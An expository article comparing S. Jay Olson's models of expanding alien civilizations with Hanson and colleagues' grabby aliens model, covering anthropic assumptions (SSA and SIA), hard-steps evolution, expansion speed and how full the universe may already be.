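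Olson uses a thought experiment to explain how past danger can raise the estimated number of expanders. In it, some danger stops all new expanders from appearing for a short time a million years ago. Light from such distant events could not have reached us yet, so the pause changes nothing we can see. But it leaves fewer domains in the future, so more human-stage civilizations arrive late. To keep humanity at the mean, α has to rise slightly, and a higher α means more expanders throughout our past light cone. In the cases Olson worked through at 0.3c, only danger concentrated at the very earliest dates lowered the estimate.

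The effect depends on holding humanity's rank fixed while the past changes. If α is fixed instead, a more dangerous past reduces the visible number, as expected. The effect also disappears if civilizations stay at home, because the arrival distribution then doesn't depend on α. So the result mainly shows how strongly the estimate depends on humanity's assumed lateness, rather than revealing something about the early universe. Olson concludes only that a hostile past cannot by itself explain why we see no expanders.

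### An upper bound

In 2018 Olson replaced the numerical search with a simple condition. He chose the value of α at which free space is disappearing fastest right now, which is

α = 1/(v³s)

where s is again 1268 Gly³ Gyr. This gives 0.0063 at 0.5c and 0.0011 at 0.9c. It makes g equal to 1/e, so about 63% of the universe is already saturated, and places humanity among the last 7% of human-stage civilizations to arrive. With a history dominated by red dwarfs the figure is 10%, so the bound is fairly insensitive to the uncertain future of F(t). It isn't a very strict bound, since one civilization in ten or fourteen really does arrive that late.

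At the bound, the expected number of visible expanders is 1/v³ − 1, which is 7 at 0.5c, 0.95 at 0.8c and 0.37 at 0.9c. The chance that α lies near the bound depends on one's prior, the probabilities one assigns before using the evidence. If every order of magnitude from 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ up to the bound is equally likely, the chance that α lies within a factor of ten of the bound is 0.1%. A prior proposed by Brian Lacki, which spreads its weight evenly over the logarithm of the logarithm, gives 3 to 10%. Both chances are small because SSA gives no reason to rule out a nearly empty universe.

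### Counting observers like us

SIA does rule it out, because a nearly empty universe contains very few civilizations like ours. In 2020 Olson worked out what follows. He starts from a log-uniform prior, which treats every order of magnitude of α as equally likely and is proportional to 1/α. If human-stage civilizations become more common in step with expanders, the number arriving today in free space is proportional to α multiplied by g, or α exp(−αsv³). Multiplying this by the prior cancels the α, and scaling the total probability to 1 gives

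p(α) = s v³ exp(−αsv³)

The average value of α under this distribution is 1/(v³s), the same as the 2018 upper bound. The expected number of visible expanders is therefore again 1/v³ − 1. To find the chance of seeing none, multiply p(α) by exp(−α(1 − v³)s) and integrate over α. The result is v³, so the chance of seeing at least one expander is

1 − v³

This is 87.5% at 0.5c, 49% at 0.8c, 27% at 0.9c and 3% at 0.99c. The answer doesn't depend on the history of planet formation or the details of cosmic expansion.

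A shorter route also follows from Olson's equations:

- Under this distribution αsv³ is exponential with mean 1, so g = exp(−αsv³) is uniform between 0 and 1.
- For a given g the chance of seeing nothing is g^(1/v³ − 1), and its average over all g from 0 to 1 is v³.

So under SIA, with this prior, the universe is as likely to be 10% full as 90% full. Kipping also weights universes by their number of observers, but he finds a peak at 63% full, which he interprets as favoring a partly filled universe. The peak appears because the probability is measured on a logarithmic scale of α, and it disappears when the probability is measured over the filled share.

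SIA puts 90 percent of the probability for α within a factor of about 60, where the prior covered a hundred orders of magnitude or more. Critics regard this power as a defect. In Nick Bostrom's "presumptuous philosopher" thought experiment, physicists are about to test two theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. The philosopher tells them not to bother, since SIA already favours the larger universe by a trillion to one. Olson's use of SIA has the same feature. If α is equally likely beforehand to be 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁵⁰, and expanders travel at 0.5c, SIA favours the first value by about 10⁴⁷ to one before any astronomical observations. Olson and Ord grant that there are reasons to be sceptical of SIA, as with every rule of this kind. Its advantage over SSA is that it needs no comparison class, because only observers with our evidence count.

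Kipping uses SIA to argue that expanders probably exist. If nothing limited the number of civilizations, SIA would lead us to expect a crowded universe, which doesn't seem to match the lack of detections so far. Something must therefore limit their number, and expanders would do so very effectively. He grants that other mechanisms could do the same, and that astronomers have searched only a tiny part of the possibilities. The argument also won't persuade anyone who would rather reject SIA.

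### Slow ships and short lives

The calculations so far take the expansion speed v as given. Olson and Ord ask what SIA implies about v itself, and about q, the chance that a human-stage civilization goes on to expand. They write α as γq, where γ is the rate at which human-stage civilizations appear, and give γ a log-uniform prior. Multiplying the observer count, γ exp(−γqv³s), by the prior, 1/γ, gives exp(−γqv³s), and integrating over all γ gives 1/(qv³s). The prior on speed is therefore reweighted by 1/v³ and the prior on q by 1/q. These weights favor slow or rare expansion because it leaves more space for civilizations like ours to appear.

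If you start out thinking that the practical speed limit is equally likely to be 0.1c or 0.9c, the weights of 1,000 and 1.37 should make you 99.9% confident in 0.1c. The update is this strong because γ is extremely uncertain. Someone who already knew γ would reweight only by the free fraction of space, which might hardly differ between the two speeds. There would be no update for someone certain from the start that nobody expands.

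A search that finds nothing reverses part of the shift. Slow expansion goes together with a high γ in this calculation, so it predicts a sky full of visible domains, about 999 on average at 0.1c. If a survey would detect a fraction k of visible expanders and detects none, the weight on each speed becomes

1 / (v³ + k(1 − v³))

With k = 0.1, the weights are 9.9 for 0.1c and 1.32 for 0.9c, and confidence in 0.1c drops from 99.9% to about 88%. With k = 0.01, it is still 98.5%. A perfect survey that found nothing would return confidence in 0.1c to the original 50%. If a survey found a domain, astronomers could work out the speed from its shape. Olson and Ord leave open what k is for existing observations, so nobody can yet say how much of the shift toward 0.1c remains.

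Reweighting q gives a gloomier result. Suppose you think q, the chance that a civilization like ours goes on to expand, is equally likely to be 90% or 1%. After weighting each value by 1/q, you should be 98.9% confident that it is 1%. Center on Long-Term Risk finds the same 1/q shift in its larger model, and Katja Grace reached a similar conclusion in 2010 from a different model.

Olson and Ord argue that a low q cannot be explained entirely by the comforting possibility that most civilizations prefer to stay at home. If q is the chance of surviving long enough multiplied by the chance of then choosing to expand, and the two are independent, SIA divides the prior for each chance by that chance's value. This makes every independent danger that all civilizations must survive more probable than we thought.

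No survey can change this, because the saturated share and the visible number both depend on γ and q only through their product. The shift reverses if humanity itself begins to expand between galaxies, because the chance of that is q, which exactly cancels the 1/q. That good news would come too late to guide decisions about survival.

The predictions about speed and survival rest on the same reasoning, so an earlier test is possible. Olson and Ord point to Breakthrough Starshot, a project to send probes to nearby stars at 0.2c, which by their reasoning should run into unexpected difficulties near the practical speed limit. If much faster craft prove practical, either the model of expanders or SIA is probably wrong, and the extra pessimism about human survival loses its basis. Starshot's failure would be weaker evidence for the reasoning, since a space project can also fail for lack of money.

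## How the grabby aliens model differs

Robin Hanson and his colleagues built their model without knowing of Olson's. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) calls a civilization "grabby" if it expands at a speed common to all such civilizations, visibly changes the space it holds, and keeps others from arising there. Olson defines his expanders similarly but treats visibility as a separate question.

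Hanson soon came across Olson's papers. In a blog post, *Hail S. Jay Olson*, he admitted that he had stopped searching the literature too early, a mistake he had often seen graduate students make. He credited Olson with seven related papers, and the finished 2021 paper calls its model a modest variation on Olson's.

The post also includes an emailed reply from Olson, who thought that most of the shared conclusions followed from the ideas that some aliens will expand at high speed and that the edge of their home galaxy won't stop them. Both lines of work then find that expanders are probably very far away, already hold much of the universe, and are likely invisible to us if they travel fast. This agreement is a good check on the mathematics but weaker evidence for the assumptions, since the two lines of work started from nearly the same ones.

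The models differ most in how often expanders appear at each point in cosmic history.

### Hard steps

Hanson's appearance rate comes from an idea that the physicist Brandon Carter published in 1983. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) describes his reasoning. Humanity appeared about halfway through the Sun's ten-billion-year life. Carter saw no link between the pace of evolution and the life of a star, so if intelligent life usually needed far less time than that to evolve, we should have appeared much earlier. He concluded that it usually needs far more, and that Earth is a rare planet where it evolved in time. The delay comes from hard steps, evolutionary transitions whose expected waiting time is much longer than the time a planet stays habitable.

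Suppose a hard step has an expected waiting time a. Within a much shorter time T, the chance of completing it is about T/a. If n such steps must all happen, the chances multiply, and only one of the n! possible orders is the right one. The chance of finishing within T is therefore about

P(T) = Tⁿ / (n! × a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ)

With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long is 2⁶ = 64 times as likely to produce a civilization. Cancer researchers have used the same model since the 1950s. A human cell typically needs six or seven rare mutations to become cancerous, and the timing of cancers follows the predicted power law.

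On the few planets where every step succeeds, the completion dates fall like n random points along the interval T. They divide it into n + 1 gaps with an average length of T/(n + 1), however hard each step was. Earth's gaps therefore contain information about n. Hanson and colleagues use two of them, out of a total habitable time of about 5.4 Gyr:

- Earth will stay habitable for complex life for about another 1.1 Gyr. Setting 5.4/(n + 1) equal to 1.1 gives n = 3.9.
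- Life appeared about 0.4 Gyr after Earth became habitable. Setting 5.4/(n + 1) equal to 0.4 gives n = 12.5.

"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" uses 6 hard steps as a conservative middle value and 3 to 12 as the plausible range. Brandon Carter proposed only one or two, partly because he thought Earth would stay habitable for another five billion years.

Two gaps are only weak evidence about the number of steps, n, because individual gaps vary so much. If n is 6, the chance of a final gap of at least 1.1 Gyr is 25%, and the chance of a first gap of at most 0.4 Gyr is 37%. If n is 2, those chances are 63% and 14%. Earth's history fits six steps well but doesn't rule out two.

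### The models part by part

Hanson and colleagues apply the power law to galaxy-sized regions as well as planets. The chance that a grabby civilization has started in a region by time t after the Big Bang is (t/k)ⁿ, where k sets the overall rate. They find that this formula matches a more detailed history of star and planet formation to within a factor of two on average, if n is at least 3 and some planets stay habitable for more than 50 Gyr. The match is worse if humanity is among the earliest civilizations.

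| Part | Olson | Hanson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance over time | Planet formation history with a lag of at least 4.5 Gyr | Power law tⁿ, with n around 6 |
| Overall rate | From an assumed lateness of humanity (SSA), or from SIA | From humanity's date, with every rank among grabby civilizations equally likely |
| Expansion speed | An input, varied from 0.1c to 0.9c in most papers | Estimated from the empty sky |
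| Cosmic expansion | Standard cosmology, including the recent acceleration | Scale factor grows as t^(2/3), with no acceleration |
| Delay before a galaxy changes | Adjustable | None |
| Waste heat and its effect on cosmic expansion | Included in the 2015 model | None |

*The main parts of the two models.*

Hanson and colleagues' simpler cosmology uses a scale factor of t^(2/3), although t^0.9 is the power law that best fits the real scale factor over the first 20 Gyr. They chose t^(2/3) because it gives less extreme results. Switching to t^0.9 has roughly the effect of tripling n.

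### What the simulation predicts

Hanson and colleagues run a simulation instead of solving equations. They scatter 100 million possible civilizations at random through a box and draw their starting dates from the power law. They then delete any that an earlier civilization's frontier would have reached before they started, and the ones left are the grabby civilizations. Changing the expansion speed only rescales distances, and changing the overall rate only rescales times, so a few runs for each value of the power n cover every case.

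Humanity's date converts the simulated times into real ones. The paper's main estimates are:

- Grabby civilizations now control 40 to 50% of the universe.
- Each will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. At the paper's galaxy density, that is a sphere 0.2 to 1.5 Gly in radius.
- Our descendants could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years.

Olson's formula for the unsaturated fraction reproduces the first estimate without a simulation. With Hanson's power law and cosmology, averaging over the dates when grabby civilizations start gives a saturated share of

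1 − 2^(−n/(n + 1))

The average saturated share is 41% for n = 3, 45% for n = 6 and 47% for n = 12. It doesn't depend on the expansion speed or the overall rate, so its large size follows almost entirely from the assumption that humanity's date is a typical one for starting to expand. Olson's SIA calculation gives a similar average, 50%.

The size of the domains and the time until a meeting depend more on n. When n is high, the starting dates are closer together, so more civilizations start before the first ones have grown large. In an example with n = 6 and expansion at 0.5c, the middle half of the estimated times until the first meeting runs from 0.5 to 2.2 Gyr. With n = 12 and expansion at 0.75c, it runs from 0.2 to 0.9 Gyr.

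If grabby civilizations grow out of human-stage ones, the grabby aliens model also limits how many quiet aliens, those that never expand, we can expect nearby. The limit depends on q, the chance that a human-stage civilization goes on to expand. With n = 6 and expansion near light speed, we should expect at least one other civilization ever to have existed in our galaxy only if q is below about one in 10,000. We should expect one to be active there now only if q is below one in ten million, even if such civilizations last a million years. Expansion at 0.5c relaxes these limits by factors of eight and four. People who think humanity has a good chance of spreading between galaxies should therefore expect to find no other civilizations in ours.

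### Is humanity early?

In Olson's model, humanity's date is ordinary before he adds any expanders. He counts only planets between 4.5 and 6 Gyr old, and most planets of that age do not lie in the distant future. Hanson and colleagues let planets stay habitable for as long as their stars allow, and they let the chance of success grow with a planet's age:

appearance rate at time t ∝ ∫ (t − b)^(n−1) × R(b) × S(t − b) db

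Here b is the date a star formed, R(b) is the rate at which suitable stars form, and S is the share of planets still habitable at a given age. About 95% of stars live longer than the Sun, some of them 2,000 times as long. With n = 6, a planet that stays habitable for 100 Gyr is a million times as likely to produce a civilization as one that stays habitable for 10 Gyr, and any civilization it produces will probably appear long after today.

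| Longest time any planet stays habitable | Hard steps | Share of civilizations that arrive before today |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Gyr | 6 | Under 10.6% |
| 15 Gyr | 3 | Under 10% |
| 20 Gyr | 2 | Under 8.4% |
| Over 1,000 Gyr | Any number | Under 1% |

*Humanity's rank if no grabby civilizations exist. The last two rows assume that small stars suit life as well as large ones do.*

Long-lived planets can thus make humanity look extremely early whatever the number of hard steps, n. A high n has the same effect at shorter lifetimes. According to the paper's abstract, more than 99% of advanced life appears after today unless n is below 3 and no planet stays habitable beyond 50 Gyr. That figure is too high for short lifetimes, where humanity's rank can be close to 10%. A rank of 10% means that one civilization in ten arrives that early, so humanity's date would need little explanation.

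Grabby civilizations would explain why we appeared so early. If they fill the universe within a few billion years, they prevent later civilizations from arising around small stars, and our date is unremarkable among the civilizations that do arise. In his reply to Hanson, Olson agreed that if the hard-steps model is right, something must soon make the universe a very different place for life. This could be a physical catastrophe that ends the universe. The alternative, he wrote, is that "we are, literally, the phase transition," meaning that expanding civilizations cause the change.

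Another solution is that planets around small stars cannot support advanced life. Many of these planets always keep one side facing their star, endure strong flares or lose their atmospheres. Hanson and colleagues reply that this explanation works only if advanced life must follow a path much like Earth's. Ocean worlds, for instance, would avoid most of these problems.

The Sun's age is some evidence against the high values of n that sharpen the puzzle. Planets around older stars have had more time to complete hard steps. If n is above about 4 and some planets stay habitable for more than 20 Gyr, fewer than 10% of the civilizations that exist by now should have a star as young as ours. Hanson and colleagues accept that this favours either a lower n or panspermia, in which life passed some hard steps elsewhere before it reached Earth.

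### What the empty sky implies about speed

Hanson and colleagues treat the empty sky as evidence that expanders are fast. Slow ones would be visible from most places where a new civilization could start, but fast ones arrive soon after their light, leaving little time to see them. In their model, a new grabby civilization probably sees no others if the expansion speed is above about 0.75c. In Olson's SIA calculation, the chance of seeing an expander falls to one half at 0.79c.

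The two thresholds are close because the underlying formulas are almost the same. Olson's chance of seeing nothing is v³. Applying his geometry to Hanson's power law gives

v^(3n/(n + 1))

For n = 6 the exponent is 2.57 and the threshold is 0.76c. As n increases, the exponent approaches 3 and the threshold approaches Olson's 0.79c.

The two approaches can lead to very different beliefs about expansion speed. Under Hanson's model with n = 6, someone who initially considers 0.1c and 0.9c equally likely should become 99.6% confident in 0.9c, because an empty sky is about 280 times as probable at that speed. Olson and Ord apply SIA before considering the sky, which makes the same person 99.9% confident in 0.1c, and even a perfect search that found nothing would only return the odds to 50:50. The empty sky favours high speed in both cases, but Hanson and colleagues do not apply the SIA weighting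 that favours low speed.

Olson's earlier papers took the expansion speed as given and calculated what would follow from each value, although Hanson's paper credits Olson, too, with estimating the speed from the empty sky.

Hanson's estimate also depends on astronomers being able to recognize a grabby domain. Hanson and his coauthors concede that if the changes are subtle, the empty sky is not evidence about expansion speed. They suggest looking for long circular arcs on the sky where domains end. Ivliev, who expects expansion to be quiet, argues that the grabby model then still limits how densely expanding civilizations fill space, but no longer how visible they are.

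### Do hard steps exist?

In 2021 Hanson and colleagues knew of no published criticism of the idea that at least some hard steps had occurred. Mills and colleagues have since proposed that there may have been no hard steps. They examine the five most popular candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and humans. The main reason to think these transitions improbable is that each seems to have happened only once.

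Mills and colleagues offer other explanations for this apparent uniqueness. A transition may have happened several times, with all but one lineage dying out. The chloroplasts of plants and algae come from an ancient merger between a cell and a photosynthetic bacterium, which biologists long thought was unique. But an amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired similar structures in a separate merger about 100 million years ago. Only three such species are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would almost certainly find no evidence of the second merger in the fossil record. The first lineage to make a transition may also take over the available habitat and prevent others from following.

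They attribute the timing of these transitions to changes in Earth's environment. Humans need at least 53 to 59% of today's atmospheric oxygen level, which Earth has reliably had for only about 400 million years, or 9% of its history. If each transition happens fairly quickly once conditions permit, humans appeared late because those conditions took a long time to develop.

Mills and colleagues do not claim to have disproved the hard-steps model, and some of their evidence fits it. Their five candidates are spaced about 0.84 Gyr apart on average, and the longest gaps are only two to three times the shortest, roughly as the model predicts. If the rise of oxygen was a lucky event, a geological version of the model could still be right. Observations of other planets could help test the model. If the origin of life is a hard step, signs of life should be rare in the atmospheres of Earth-like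 planets. If the hard step is photosynthesis, oxygen-free biospheres could be common, but oxygen-rich ones should be rare.

Hanson's model already allows for ordinary delays, which shorten the time available for hard steps but keep the power law. It has a problem only if every transition was a delay, in which case Earth's history would look more like the fixed lag in Olson's model. Kipping thinks the criticism weakens the impact of the grabby aliens model, and he designed his own model to work without hard steps.

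Some of the results would still hold. If expanders appeared at a constant rate starting at the Big Bang (n = 1), the formulas above give a saturated share of 29% and a speed threshold of 0.63c. Humanity would also still look early if planets around small stars can support life for trillions of years. The predicted domain sizes and meeting times would change more because they depend on how tightly the starting dates cluster.

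### Who belongs in the comparison

The deadline argument relies on the self-sampling assumption (SSA). If we compare humanity with other civilizations that arise on their own planets, we appear surprisingly early unless something prevents later ones from arising. Barta (2023) objects in *The Grabby Alien Observer Paradox* that the same reasoning counts against grabby aliens. Their members would vastly outnumber observers like us, so if we should be surprised not to live around a red dwarf, we should also be surprised not to be grabby.

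One reply is to exclude grabby aliens from the comparison because we know we aren't among them. But the same reasoning would exclude red-dwarf civilizations, since we know we don't live around a red dwarf, and that would remove the original puzzle. Another reply is that grabby domains may contain hardly any observers, for example if unconscious machines do all the expanding. Barta finds this unappealing because even a tiny population density would produce an enormous number of observers over such large volumes. The possibility is still hard to dismiss if self-replicating probes do the expanding, and Kipping simply assumes that transformed regions stop producing observers of the relevant kind.

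Hanson and colleagues use humanity's date in a different way when they estimate how common grabby civilizations are. They treat today as a possible starting date for a grabby civilization, whether or not humanity ever expands. They compare this to judging a strange planet's gravity by how high you think you could jump, which is useful evidence even if you never jump.

The comparison works only if human-stage civilizations are equally likely to become grabby at any date and do so quickly, which Hanson and colleagues take to mean within ten million years. If humanity still has hard steps ahead, expansion typically starts much later than the human stage, so today's date is a poor guide to when it starts. The empty sky also suggests that we are early, because early civilizations have fewer others to see. In the example with n = 6 and expansion at 0.5c, three quarters of grabby civilizations start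 more than 15.25 Gyr after the Big Bang, compared with 13.8 Gyr for us.

SIA avoids Barta's objection because it counts only civilizations that arise at our date in free space. It also removes the need for a deadline, because the number of civilizations that arise later makes no difference. Expanders can still be likely, but now because SIA favours a universe where civilizations like ours are common, and some of those will probably expand.

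Tristan Cook's replication for the Center on Long-Term Risk shows how much the results depend on the choice of anthropic assumption. He varies the number and difficulty of the hard steps, the lifetimes of planets and the habitability of the early universe, while holding fixed the evidence that we arose about 4.5 Gyr into our planet's 5.5 Gyr of habitability and see no grabby civilizations. Under SIA, many grabby civilizations almost certainly lie in our future light cone, the region humanity could ever affect. Under SSA, applied only to civilizations that have not expanded, he finds an 85% chance that there are none.

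The self-sampling assumption (SSA) can favour an empty future because a lack of life around red dwarfs rules out late civilizations just as well as a deadline does. Its answer therefore reverses when life around long-lived stars is taken as certain. Among a million random universes, the one that best fits the evidence under both rules has grabby civilizations but no life around red dwarfs. In that universe, there are five hard steps, and 2.5% of human-stage civilizations become grabby. The grabby civilizations expand at 0.8c and already control 22% of the universe.
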